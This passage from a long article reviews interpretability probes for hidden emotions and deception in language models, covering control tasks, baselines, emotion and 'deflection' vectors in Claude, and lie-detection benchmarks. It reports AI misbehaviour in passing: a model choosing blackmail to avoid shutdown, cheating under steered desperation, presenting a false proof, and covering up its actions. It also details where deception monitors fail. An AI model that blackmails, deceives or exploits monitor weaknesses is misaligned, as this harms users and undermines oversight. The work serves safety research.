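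Felt anger raises the probe's score by only 0.1 when the display is angry but by 0.5 when it is calm, a difference the two averages don't show. Since the warm reply is a calm display, this flawed probe might still be useful for it.

The probe would have looked very different if the researchers had left out cells. With only characters who show what they feel, they would have compared 0.9 with 0.1 and found that the probe worked very well, but they couldn't have known whether it detected feeling or expression. With only characters who show the opposite of what they feel, they would have compared 0.6 with 0.8, and the probe would have seemed to work backwards.

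### What a probe has to do

To support the claim that a model attributes hidden anger to the Assistant, a probe has to meet five requirements:

1. It must predict the felt emotion better than the visible reply does. If a clipped sentence gives the mood away, the replies don't really match, and a reader could do without the probe.
2. It must identify the right character. When researchers vary the emotions of the user and the Assistant independently, the score should follow the Assistant's and ignore the user's.
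3. It must separate hidden anger from absent anger. This takes control cases with an equally polite reply and nothing to hide. A second probe, for calm, could help with the possibility that the model doesn't represent the Assistant's mood at all, since in that case neither probe should respond.
4. It must work in situations unlike those in its training set. A probe that researchers build from office quarrels should also work on a rude customer.
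5. It must follow a state that the model uses. No score can establish this, so researchers also have to intervene on the activations, for example by steering.

The first four requirements are a matter of careful comparison, and a probe can appear to meet them when it doesn't.

### Detecting the opening instead of the mood

In many paired datasets, the opening reveals the label. For example, Cameron's scenario contains the word "desperate", so a high probe score on Cameron's calm replies may reflect how the model represents Cameron at that moment, or only the lingering effect of that word.

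Kumar found clear signs of this problem in probes for deception. He gave Gemma 3 models factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers, then trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. The probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model had given the correct answer anyway. A detector of false answers should have done worse on these cases, yet for the largest model the AUROC was 0.998 on them and 1.000 on the false answers. The probe was evidently responding to the instruction to lie, or to some state that the instruction produced. Kumar notes that this state could be an intention to deceive, but the result is equally compatible with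 a probe that recognizes the prompt.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data, the choice of layer or the method of combining tokens did.

A text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words but not the activations, is of limited use against this problem. It also detects "desperate" if it is given Cameron's whole transcript. With only the calm replies, it detects little, and the probe can outperform it just by using information about the opening that remains in the activations.

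Changing the opening is better. Researchers can convey the emotion through events without naming it, as the Tylenol prompt does. They can also keep the word but change the situation, for instance by writing that Cameron was desperate until a better job offer arrived that morning. A probe for Cameron's present mood should then give a low score, while a probe that responds to the word should not.

### Detecting topic or style

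Even without a telltale opening, the two sets may differ in subject or phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes that flag malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new questions from the datasets they were trained on. Their accuracy never exceeded 44% on malicious questions from two other datasets, and in one case it was zero. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets.

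Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the grammar the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had mostly learned how malicious requests in these datasets are worded.

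The same thing would happen in an emotion dataset if angry characters mostly talked about betrayal and calm ones about gardening. Sofroniew and colleagues prevented the crudest form of this problem by using the same 100 topics for every emotion, but the writer of the stories could still have given angry characters shorter sentences.

Some probes do pick up more than the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a question requires of a model. On 220 questions with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for three text-only baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' word-sequence test to the errors of safety classifiers. Probes on the classifiers' internal states caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed, while the text features caught 7% to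 56%. The probes caught more in all six comparisons, by at least 21.6 percentage points.

Researchers have to check case by case whether a probe depends on surface patterns. A weak baseline can also exaggerate a probe's advantage, as it did when Kumar's text-only classifier did worse than guessing on the two largest models. For hidden emotion, a demanding baseline would be a strong language model that reads only the reply and guesses the mood.

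The other main remedy is to test the probe on types of scenario that were absent from training. Holding out a random tenth of the transcripts isn't enough, because they share templates and quirks with the rest. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on five types of dialogue to detect emotions that a character holds throughout a conversation. The probe did well on unseen dialogues of the same types, but when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little recognizable emotion.

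Kumar tested transfer between three kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. The second figure is far worse than guessing, so the probe usually ranked honest statements as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

Changes of style were easier to handle. When the largest model answered in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's, ordinary probes did no better than chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training set, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. He concludes that the original probes failed because their training data were too narrow. That is plausible for style, but a system prompt still produced the deception in these tests, so the improved probe may have learned to recognize the instruction in any style.

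### Learning the task from the labels

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the cases, including a meaningless one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with probes on ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The probe has to memorize each word's tag because grammar doesn't help with this task.

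They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on real tags, but it learned random tags almost as well. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Its higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

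*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected that a high score on random labels may not be due to the probe alone. Its method, which gets the answer by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The representation may still help with the control task when the labels are random, because if the activations identify the word, they supply half of what is needed to look up its tag.

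The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists control tasks among the standard checks on probes. Researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

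The same method would work for hidden emotion. Researchers could shuffle the felt-emotion labels among dialogues that share a displayed emotion, such as all those in which the speaker appears calm, and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. This shuffling preserves any correlation between displayed and felt emotion. If the original probe does no better than the second, it has learned nothing about the felt emotion beyond that correlation.

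### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions. This happened because they had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT. It gives the model entirely random weights, runs it on 300 film reviews and looks for activations that correlate with whether the review is positive. Many do, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

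Some misleading results come from running many tests. A study that tests 171 emotions at 60 layers makes 10,260 comparisons, and about 500 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if there were no real effects. Standard statistical corrections address this, but they don't address a probe that scores well above chance on a network with random weights. This can happen because random weights still pass on information about which words occurred, so a review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful".

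Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy both with chance and with its accuracy on an untrained copy of the same network. If a probe for hidden anger works equally well on the untrained copy, its success comes from the words of the transcript and not from anything the model learned about people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder comparisons, such as re-randomizing one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. A check that needs less compute is to keep the trained model and draw, say, a thousand random directions in its activation space. If 200 of them separate the calm cases from the frustrated ones as well as the anger direction does, the separation is little evidence that the direction represents anger.

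All of these checks assume the labels are correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and labels for hidden emotion have the same problem. The label "desperate" comes from Cameron's scenario, but the model may represent Cameron as resigned, or may stop representing Cameron's mood once the conversation turns to next quarter's projects. Scoring against the label would then mark down a probe that detected this correctly and give full marks to one that only recognized the scenario.

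## Probing for emotions a character has but does not show

An emotion that a character hides is hard to label, so Sofroniew and colleagues began their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotions that characters show. The resulting vectors track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than a mood that lasts through a conversation. They then used a classifier to search for a lasting mood but did not trust the results. But the search did find a set of directions that become active when a character does not express an emotion the situation calls for. One becomes active when a user insults Claude and Claude answers calmly.

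### Emotion vectors from stories

The 171 emotion vectors come from short stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who feel each emotion. The prompt banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one "angry" story, a neighbour has ignored three requests to trim a pine tree, the tree has fallen on the narrator's roof, and the narrator puts a coffee mug down so hard that it shatters. In one "calm" story, a man learns that his party is cancelled because the office has flooded, and gets on with his reports.

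The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average across all emotions. These raw vectors also responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues, which contain no emotion and exclude even polite phrases such as "I'd be happy to help". They found these directions with principal component analysis and took enough of them to cover half the variance. To remove a direction u of length 1 from a vector v, one replaces v with v − (v · u)u, which has no component along u. The main findings hold without this step, which mostly reduces jumps in the score from one token to the next.

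The finished vectors passed several checks. On a large collection of documents and chats, each vector scored highest on passages that illustrate its emotion. Within the training stories, scores peaked where the character's feeling comes through. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which words it makes more likely, and for "desperate" these include "urgent" and "bankrupt". The researchers also tested whether the vectors had absorbed plot details from the stories, such as pawn shops and eviction notices. When they added a vector to the activations and asked the model what had just happened, it did not invent such events and answered that the conversation had only begun.

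Similar emotions also have similar vectors. The direction in which the 171 vectors differ most runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and it correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81 for the 45 emotions with such ratings. (The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The next direction roughly separates intense emotions from mild ones, with r = 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues put little emphasis on this structure because they expect that a much simpler representation of the words would also show it. A critic has since taken that point further.

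### What the vectors track

In most of these checks, everything in the text points to the same emotion. A user with an eviction notice is desperate, the situation is desperate, and a sympathetic reply will sound worried. To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. In another, the user calls the last response completely unhelpful. The scores at the end of each message correlated at only r = 0.11 with those at the colon just before the reply. The score for "loving" rose at the colon in every case.

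The scores at the colon also predict the reply. The model continued each conversation for 20 tokens, and the average scores on these tokens correlated with the scores at the colon at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message. The sample is only eight messages, but the gap is large. So the vectors do more than pick up the user's anger, which is one way a probe could mislead. But a score that predicts how a reply will sound measures what the Assistant is about to express. If the model represented the Assistant as furious but about to be polite, the score would probably reflect the politeness.

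The scores depend on context as well as on the current words. The two messages about an anniversary party differ only in whether the marriage has been "really hard" or "really good". In the early layers, the scores differ mostly at that word and hardly at all on the identical sentence about the party. In the later layers, they differ throughout that sentence, and at the colon the "happy" score is much higher for the couple who are doing well. The model seems to be preparing a celebratory reply for that couple and a careful one for the other.

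With the Tylenol messages, the early layers show no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" score is clearly higher for the overdose, especially at the colon. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in steps in a similar message, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell. In the overdose message, the fear score is already high on the user's own words, although the user claims to feel great. The score therefore reflects how alarming the situation is, not what the user shows or, apparently, feels, and it would be wrong to read it as the user's hidden fear.

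The later layers also handle negation. When a user writes about not feeling an emotion, that emotion's score in the early layers is almost as high as it would be without the "not", but by the late layers it is close to zero.

The model can also keep two people's emotions apart. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts that give two people different emotions and then refer to both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" score was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. A character's emotion therefore need not be active at every token, because the model can retrieve it when the character is mentioned again.

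For these reasons, Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors "local". When Claude tells a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions, and they may go back to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

### Separate directions for the two speakers

In a conversation, a model has to track at least two moods. Sofroniew and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the four types of vector from their dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

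The model appears to have one direction for "the person now speaking is angry" and another for "the other person is angry". The vector for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns is very similar to the one for the human's anger on the human's turns. The vectors for each one's anger on the other's turns are also very similar to each other, but nearly orthogonal to the first pair. Neither direction is specific to the Assistant, since dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls the representations "relationally indexed", because they depend on each person's role in the exchange. Sofroniew and colleagues add that there could still be a direction specific to the Assistant that their methods missed.

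When the Assistant replies warmly to an insult, the user's anger and the Assistant's should lie along different directions, so a probe can in principle measure any anger the Assistant has without picking up the user's. The choice of training data matters, though. The vectors from the stories mostly resemble those for the present speaker. On messages that imply an emotion without naming it, scores from one set of vectors accounted for 66% of the variation in scores from the other, averaged over emotions. But the agreement was much weaker for "calm" and "loving", which a warm reply is most likely to display. Researchers who rely on a "calm" probe should check whether they get the same result with different training data.

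The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to encode the present speaker's reaction. The direction for "the other speaker is angry" is most similar to the present-speaker directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" (cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.36). When Sofroniew and colleagues added this vector to the activations after a plain "Hi, Claude", the model apologised for an inconvenience that nobody had mentioned. If the other speaker is nervous, the closest present-speaker emotions are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Intense emotions in one speaker tend to go with milder ones in the other (r = −0.47), but the pleasantness of one speaker's emotions is almost uncorrelated with that of the other's (r = 0.07). Uneven writing in the artificial dialogues could explain part of this.

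If the pairing of anger with contrition is real, the model may produce the warm reply because it represents the Assistant as sorry, rather than calm or secretly angry. The apology would then be sincere.

### The search for a lasting hidden mood

Since the story-based vectors follow the emotion of the moment, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would follow a character's mood at every token, whatever the character was talking about. They created texts of five types. Each begins with a scenario that states how a character feels, and the types differ in what the character does next. A logistic regression classifier then had to name the character's emotion, out of 15, from the activations on that character's turns. On a held-out tenth of the texts, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, it scored as follows:

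| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Chats about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story whose characters show a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The classifier correctly identifies a hidden emotion in three cases out of four, slightly more often than an expressed one. Although this looks like the result the search was meant to find, the higher accuracy on hidden emotions is a reason for suspicion, because a classifier that detects emotions should do best when the character's words agree with the emotion.

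The classifier's accuracy drops to 0.386 on neutral chat. For this type, the researchers took existing conversations without emotional content and had a model write only the scenario that precedes them. For the other four types, a model wrote the scenario and the rest together, so it knew the character's emotion while writing the character's lines, and that emotion may have affected the wording despite the instructions. The drop may mean that the classifier depends on such traces, although small talk may also give the probed model less reason to represent a mood. The accuracy on neutral chat is still nearly six times chance, but the scenario names the emotion outright, and the activations on later words may just carry that name along.

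Sofroniew and colleagues rejected the classifier because it failed to pick out emotional passages in ordinary documents, a test that the story-based vectors had passed easily. Its scores on those documents were also very low overall, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues.

They offer two explanations of how a lasting mood could exist and still escape such a probe. One is that the model represents it nonlinearly. Suppose two numbers in the activations have the same sign when a character is angry and opposite signs when the character is calm. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean anger, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean calm. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate these cases, but a small neural network could.

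The other explanation involves attention. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. It also computes a query for each later token, compares it with the earlier keys, and copies in the values whose keys match. A character's mood could be stored in the keys and values of the tokens where it first became clear until a later query matches them. The 16 texts about two people fit this explanation, since the emotion came back when the text returned to the person who felt it.

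Such a mood may also not exist. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, because brains maintain states over time. A transformer can look up earlier tokens as needed, so an Assistant that seems to be in the same mood for an hour may just be retrieving the same emotion repeatedly.

### Deflected emotion

In one of the five types of dialogue, the character hides one emotion behind another. Sofroniew and colleagues used these dialogues, including Cameron's, to build a vector for each hidden emotion. They followed the same method as for the stories but used only the activations on the character's own replies.

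The vector for hidden anger has a very low cosine similarity to the vector for open anger, although one would expect some resemblance if it captured anger that a character feels but does not show. It is closer to the vectors for "docile" and "hurt", emotions that people tend to show in place of anger, but that resemblance explains only a small part of it. After the researchers removed nearly everything that it shared with the story-based vectors (the directions that cover 99% of their variance), about 80% of its length remained, and this remainder still made words related to anger more likely.

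The passages on which the vectors scored highest suggest what they represent. The anger vector responds to people who say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they have reason to be angry. The desperation vector responds when someone is asked whether anything is wrong and says it's just family stuff. In each case, the situation implies an emotion that the speaker does not express, so Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors. The vectors for positive emotions are harder to interpret, perhaps because people rarely hide joy and have no standard way of doing it.

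Steering gives similar results. In the test scenarios, the model reads that a man called David feels a strong emotion and that a friend has offered help, then writes David's answer. Without steering, David says openly how he feels. When the researchers added the deflection vector for fear, David insisted that he wasn't afraid of anything, although a creditor had threatened to kill him. With the deflection vector for sadness, he said that he was fine and just needed to be alone. Subtracting the story-based vector for sadness also removed the sadness from his answer, but David was then glad and excited a week after his grandmother's death. Adding the deflection vector therefore seems to make David hide his emotion, while subtracting the story-based vector seems to remove it. Anger fits this pattern less well. With the deflection vector for anger, David no longer raged about his wife's infidelity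 but said that he was hurt, which replaces the anger without denying it.

The researchers then gave Claude nine messages much like the insult that leads to the warm reply. In each, the user attacked the AI, for example by calling it useless or its output garbage. Claude answered calmly, and on its turn the anger deflection vector was active while the story-based vector for anger was not. In eight other messages, the user reported an injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings. Claude did not hold back its negative reaction to these, and the deflection vector stayed inactive. It also stayed inactive on messages about quiet evenings and on plain facts, once the researchers had removed its overlap with the story-based vectors.

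The anger deflection vector also became active in longer tasks. In one test, Claude plays an office assistant that can resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The vector's activation rose as Claude wrote a threatening email in calm, professional language. Activation of the story-based anger vector was low at that point but high on other people's angry messages. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, activation of the anger deflection vector rose on phrases such as "I may have misunderstood".

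### Concealed or only unexpressed

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret these vectors as representing the deflection of an emotion that would be plausible in the situation, rather than anger that the Assistant has and hides. One of their reasons is that adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, whereas real inner anger should have made blackmail more likely. This argument is weaker for anger, because adding the story-based anger vector raised the blackmail rate only at low strengths. At high strengths, the model told the whole company what it knew instead of using it to bargain. Hidden anger also doesn't necessarily lead to more blackmail.

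A better reason for caution is that every character in the training data hides an emotion, so training could not teach the vectors to distinguish concealed anger from an absence of anger where one would expect it. Someone who really isn't bothered by insults also stays calm when insulted. The control messages do not test this distinction, because the quiet evenings and plain facts contain no insult, and the injustices get an emotional reply. To test it, researchers could insult the Assistant under two system prompts, one that leads the model to represent it as truly unbothered and one that describes it as privately stung, and use the same polite reply for both. If anger deflection is equally active in the two cases, it does not distinguish hidden anger from no anger.

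The deflection vectors are also active on some strongly positive messages, which is hard to explain. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect an influence they failed to remove. In their list of messages, the positive ones all praise the AI ("You are a good AI") and the hostile ones all attack it, threaten it or try to order it around, while the other messages are about something else. Part of the signal might therefore come from the user addressing the Assistant personally, whether in praise or in anger. Hostile messages about a third party and friendly ones about the Assistant would help to test this.

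The deflection vector for desperation raises a similar doubt. During training tasks, it was active while the model worked through lists of candidate words for a puzzle or wrote increasingly tangled loops of code. A person doing this might well be desperate and not say so. But the vector might also respond to the structure of the task, in which repeated attempts fail to meet the constraints.

The vectors are still useful for interpreting the warm reply. When a user insults Claude, its activations mark anger as relevant but unexpressed, so the model probably isn't ignoring the mood that an insult would normally cause. This is some evidence against the view that the model represents no mood at all, but it doesn't settle whether the Assistant is calm or hiding something.

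### Evidence from other models

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Tak and colleagues (2025) identified linear representations of the emotions that other language models infer a character to have, and Zhao and colleagues found hierarchically organised representations of users' emotions, also in other models. A model needs this kind of inference to attribute a hidden emotion, because it has to work out from the situation what the character's words do not reveal, but it must also keep the inferred emotion separate from the displayed one.

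Ogunlana (2026) independently replicated the story method on a smaller scale. According to Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the replication's stories for 12 emotions, using the same prompt and the same number of topics (100) as the original. Of the 1,300 texts, 493 had to be discarded, almost all because they named an emotion despite the ban. Anyone replicating the method with a weaker model therefore has to check the stories before building vectors from them.

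A related study, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue et al., 2026), looked for a direction that separates painful situations from others in 25 open models. Its sentences describe an event and end with "I feel:", and the other situations include frightening, sad and neutral ones. According to Barenholtz, the direction separated held-out sentences with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. One set of sentences describes injuries that explicitly cause no pain. It resembles the control that is missing for deflected anger, because the event occurs without the usual feeling. These sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3, depending on the model, on a scale where painful sentences average about +0.7 and the others about −0.7. The direction thus seems to respond to the feeling and, to some extent, to the event that normally causes it.

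The closest work on masked emotion in an open model is still the attempt to train Gemma out of its distress, in which emotion in the middle layers fell along with the visible frustration. A deflection vector for Gemma would make that test more demanding. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that training against emotional expression might teach a model to mask its emotions. If that happened to Gemma, its deflection score should rise as its visible frustration falls.

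### Emotion or word association

Barenholtz objects that much of this evidence could come from word meanings. A story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if none of them contains the word "grief". A classifier can use this shared vocabulary whether or not the model represents the concept of grief or who is grieving.

To measure how well vocabulary alone works, Barenholtz replaced the language model with static word vectors. Each word gets one list of 300 numbers, which older methods compute from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. A word has the same vector wherever it appears, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story in Ogunlana's collection by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order, and then followed the procedure for computing emotion vectors.

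On topics that Barenholtz had held out, this crude method separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors. It assigned 41% to 51% of stories to the right emotion, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion. Barenholtz got 28% to 33% without any training stories, by comparing each story with the vectors for the emotions' names. On a large set of comments written by people, the AUROC fell by only about 0.01 when he left out every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym. Word averages also gave painless injuries a much lower score than painful ones, so the painless-injury control does not rule out an explanation by vocabulary either.

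Sofroniew and colleagues' original study answered the general form of this objection in two ways. It banned emotion words, though Barenholtz's results show that the ban achieves little. It also used messages in which only a number changes. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test these messages or steering, and he expects the best evidence about the model itself to come from both. The party messages provide similar evidence. The static vector for "party" is the same after "hard" as after "good", so a difference on those identical words must come from something the model carried forward. The same is true when the word "her" brings back a friend's calm. These results show that the model combines words in context and connects an emotion with a person, which a list of word associations cannot do. They do not show that the model carries forward anything more than the association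 of a word like "hard".

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a different objection, that the vectors may track situations people describe in emotional language. On this view, what Sofroniew and colleagues call desperation is the model's representation of an agent running out of options, and the vector captures only the part that overlaps with a human emotion word. The "terrified" score rises on the words of a user who feels great after an overdose, which fits this view quite well.

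Peiris's main evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model had to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" score rose while it tried and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong answer is anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, but people are often pleased with wrong answers, or relieved to have anything to hand in. Peiris also notes that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more without making its text sound desperate, and argues that real desperation would show. This assumes that an emotion which drives behaviour must be visible in the text, which is the point in dispute when a character hides an emotion.

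Peiris proposes a test that is more useful than these arguments. It would compute emotion scores for two episodes, documented by Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview covered up what it had done. Sparse autoencoder features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in both episodes, but Anthropic did not report emotion scores for either. Peiris argues that if the scores are flat while the concealment features are active, whatever matters for safety lies outside the space of the emotion vectors, and a monitor built on them would miss it. The deflection vectors already show that this can happen, because most of their length lies outside the space of the story-based vectors. Flat scores for open anger or fear would therefore not rule out that the model represents an emotion as present but unexpressed. To check for that, researchers would also have to run the deflection vectors on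 the same episodes.

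## Probing for lies, honest mistakes and role-play

Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly answers that the Java Trench is part of the Indian Ocean. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) got it to answer "Pacific Ocean" by adding a request for factual answers and one worked example to the prompt.

A model that wrongly says the trench is in the Pacific may not know where it is, may know but make a mistake, may be lying, or may be writing the lines of a character who believes the trench is there. The sentence is the same in each case, just as the warm reply is the same whether the Assistant is calm or frustrated. But researchers can look up where the trench is and ask the model about it separately, and they can do neither for Cameron's desperation. Factual statements are therefore useful for testing how well probes work when the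 labels are fairly reliable.

### Ignorance and error

To sort false answers by cause, Simhi and colleagues first tested what each model knew. They asked every question six times in a neutral format, once for the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness. If the correct answer never appeared, they counted the fact as missing, and if it appeared every time, they counted it as known. They left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

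They then asked the known questions again in four settings that might cause errors. The mildest is the request for factual answers that led to the wrong location for the Java Trench. Another is a story, with typos, about a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The harshest puts three wrongly answered questions before the real one. Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrongly answered 4% to 24% of the questions they had always got right before.

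Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the model knew, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on facts it didn't know.

Activations distinguish errors on known facts from errors on missing facts only moderately well. A linear classifier had to sort answers into these two kinds of error and correct answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. At the highest layer, it was right 60% to 70% of the time in the harshest setting and about half the time in the others. Some of this success may come from the questions, since those a model can't answer probably concern more obscure people and places. A classifier could detect that obscurity without detecting what the model knows.

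Comparing errors on known facts with correct answers avoids most of this problem, because the model has the relevant knowledge in both cases. Here a classifier trained in the harshest setting also worked on the story about Bob, with accuracy only about 5% lower than one trained on that story. But the classifier has to learn from the model's own errors. Different models get different known facts wrong, and a classifier trained on false answers that another model had invented did worse. Simhi and colleagues could also predict errors from the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, so whatever causes these mistakes seems to be at least partly in place by then.

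### Lies and sincere statements

Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, so an honest mistake isn't a lie. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one of the best-known lie probes. They placed the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at the statements' tokens. They then tested the probe on situations in which a model deceives without being told to, such as hiding insider trading. Both halves of the training data contain the same statements, so the probe can't separate them by the statements' wording, but it could separate them by detecting which instruction came first.

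Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues also ran four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on these prompted lies when the models were more capable, but both probes did much worse on models trained to conceal something.

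Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies generated by four open models, and it covers several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them. A model may deny knowing the answer to a question when the user has stated a harmful purpose. It may choose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claim the opposite of its established self-description.

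The false denials are the hardest to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty, had an AUROC of 0.12 on them, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Having another language model read the transcript was the benchmark's best method overall, but it can't detect these lies either, because the transcript doesn't show what the tested model knows.

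Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a middle layer. Its AUROC on the same data was 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. The lies scored higher than most honest replies in the same dataset, but not high enough to stand out from ordinary conversation. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss every lie when the false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%.

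The agents in *AgentDecept* ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. The probe therefore can't have detected the state of the model that did the falsifying. It must have relied on evidence of deception in the text. Such a probe is useful for monitoring, but it couldn't distinguish an honest reply from a dishonest one with the same words.

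Probes also transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another, as Kumar's figures for role-play and contradicted beliefs suggested. Al Zami and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B. On average, a probe scored 0.983 on its own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset combinations scored worse than chance. Specialised probes don't fully solve the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* matched probes to 16 types of deception, and the matching probe was among the three best for only 8 of them. Several types were easy for many probes to detect, so the probes may partly be detecting a general intention to deceive.

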